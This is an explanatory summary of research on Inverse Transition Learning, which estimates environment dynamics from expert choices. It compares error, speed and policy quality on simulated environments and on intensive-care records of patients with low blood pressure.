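The constraints improved decisions much more than they improved the estimated dynamics. Compared with using observed frequencies alone, Inverse Transition Learning reduced the error in the dynamics by 3% on the grid and 8% in the random environments. The errors appear to be sums of absolute differences over all states and actions, with a maximum of 200 on the grid and 150 in the random environments. If so, the recovered tables still had more than two thirds of the maximum error (calculated here). The Bayesian errors are higher partly because they reflect many sampled tables. Sampling without the constraints gave errors of 160 and 127, so the constraints helped only a little there too.

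Counting bits explains the pattern. In a grid state with four actions, there are 15 possible sets of good actions, so the expert's choices in all 25 states can convey at most 98 bits. Finding the whole table to within 0.01 would take about 5,640 bits (both figures were calculated for this report). The expert's choices show which actions are better for one reward, which is what the policy for that reward needs. Under a new reward, the gain in the random environments shrank to four percentage points, and the Bayesian version did worse than observed frequencies alone.

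Inverse Transition Learning was also much faster than the softmax method, taking 0.3 seconds on the grid instead of 117. It was more reliable when the data were poor. In the worst 1% of cases on the grid, its policies earned an average of 104, compared with 56 for the softmax method. The Bayesian version did about as well as the basic one in those cases but took four hours.

The researchers then applied the method to records of 1,684 intensive-care admissions of patients with low blood pressure, which contained about 100,000 transitions. They sorted patients into 36 states and treatments into four: none, a drug that raises blood pressure, intravenous fluid, or both. The policy from Inverse Transition Learning chose a treatment that doctors commonly used in every state, compared with 52% of states for observed frequencies and 56% for the softmax method. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy,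 because the constraints force the method to prefer the treatments doctors used. Nobody knows the patients' true transition probabilities, so the researchers could not measure the error in the estimated dynamics.

In one patient state, doctors never gave fluid alone, so the estimate based on observed frequencies made every outcome equally likely. The softmax method put all the probability on a single next state, which the researchers consider medically implausible. Inverse Transition Learning gave a nearly uniform prediction that slightly favoured some outcomes. If the doctors were right to avoid giving fluid alone, it would have led to worse results than the treatments they chose, but we cannot tell from their choices what would have happened to the patients.
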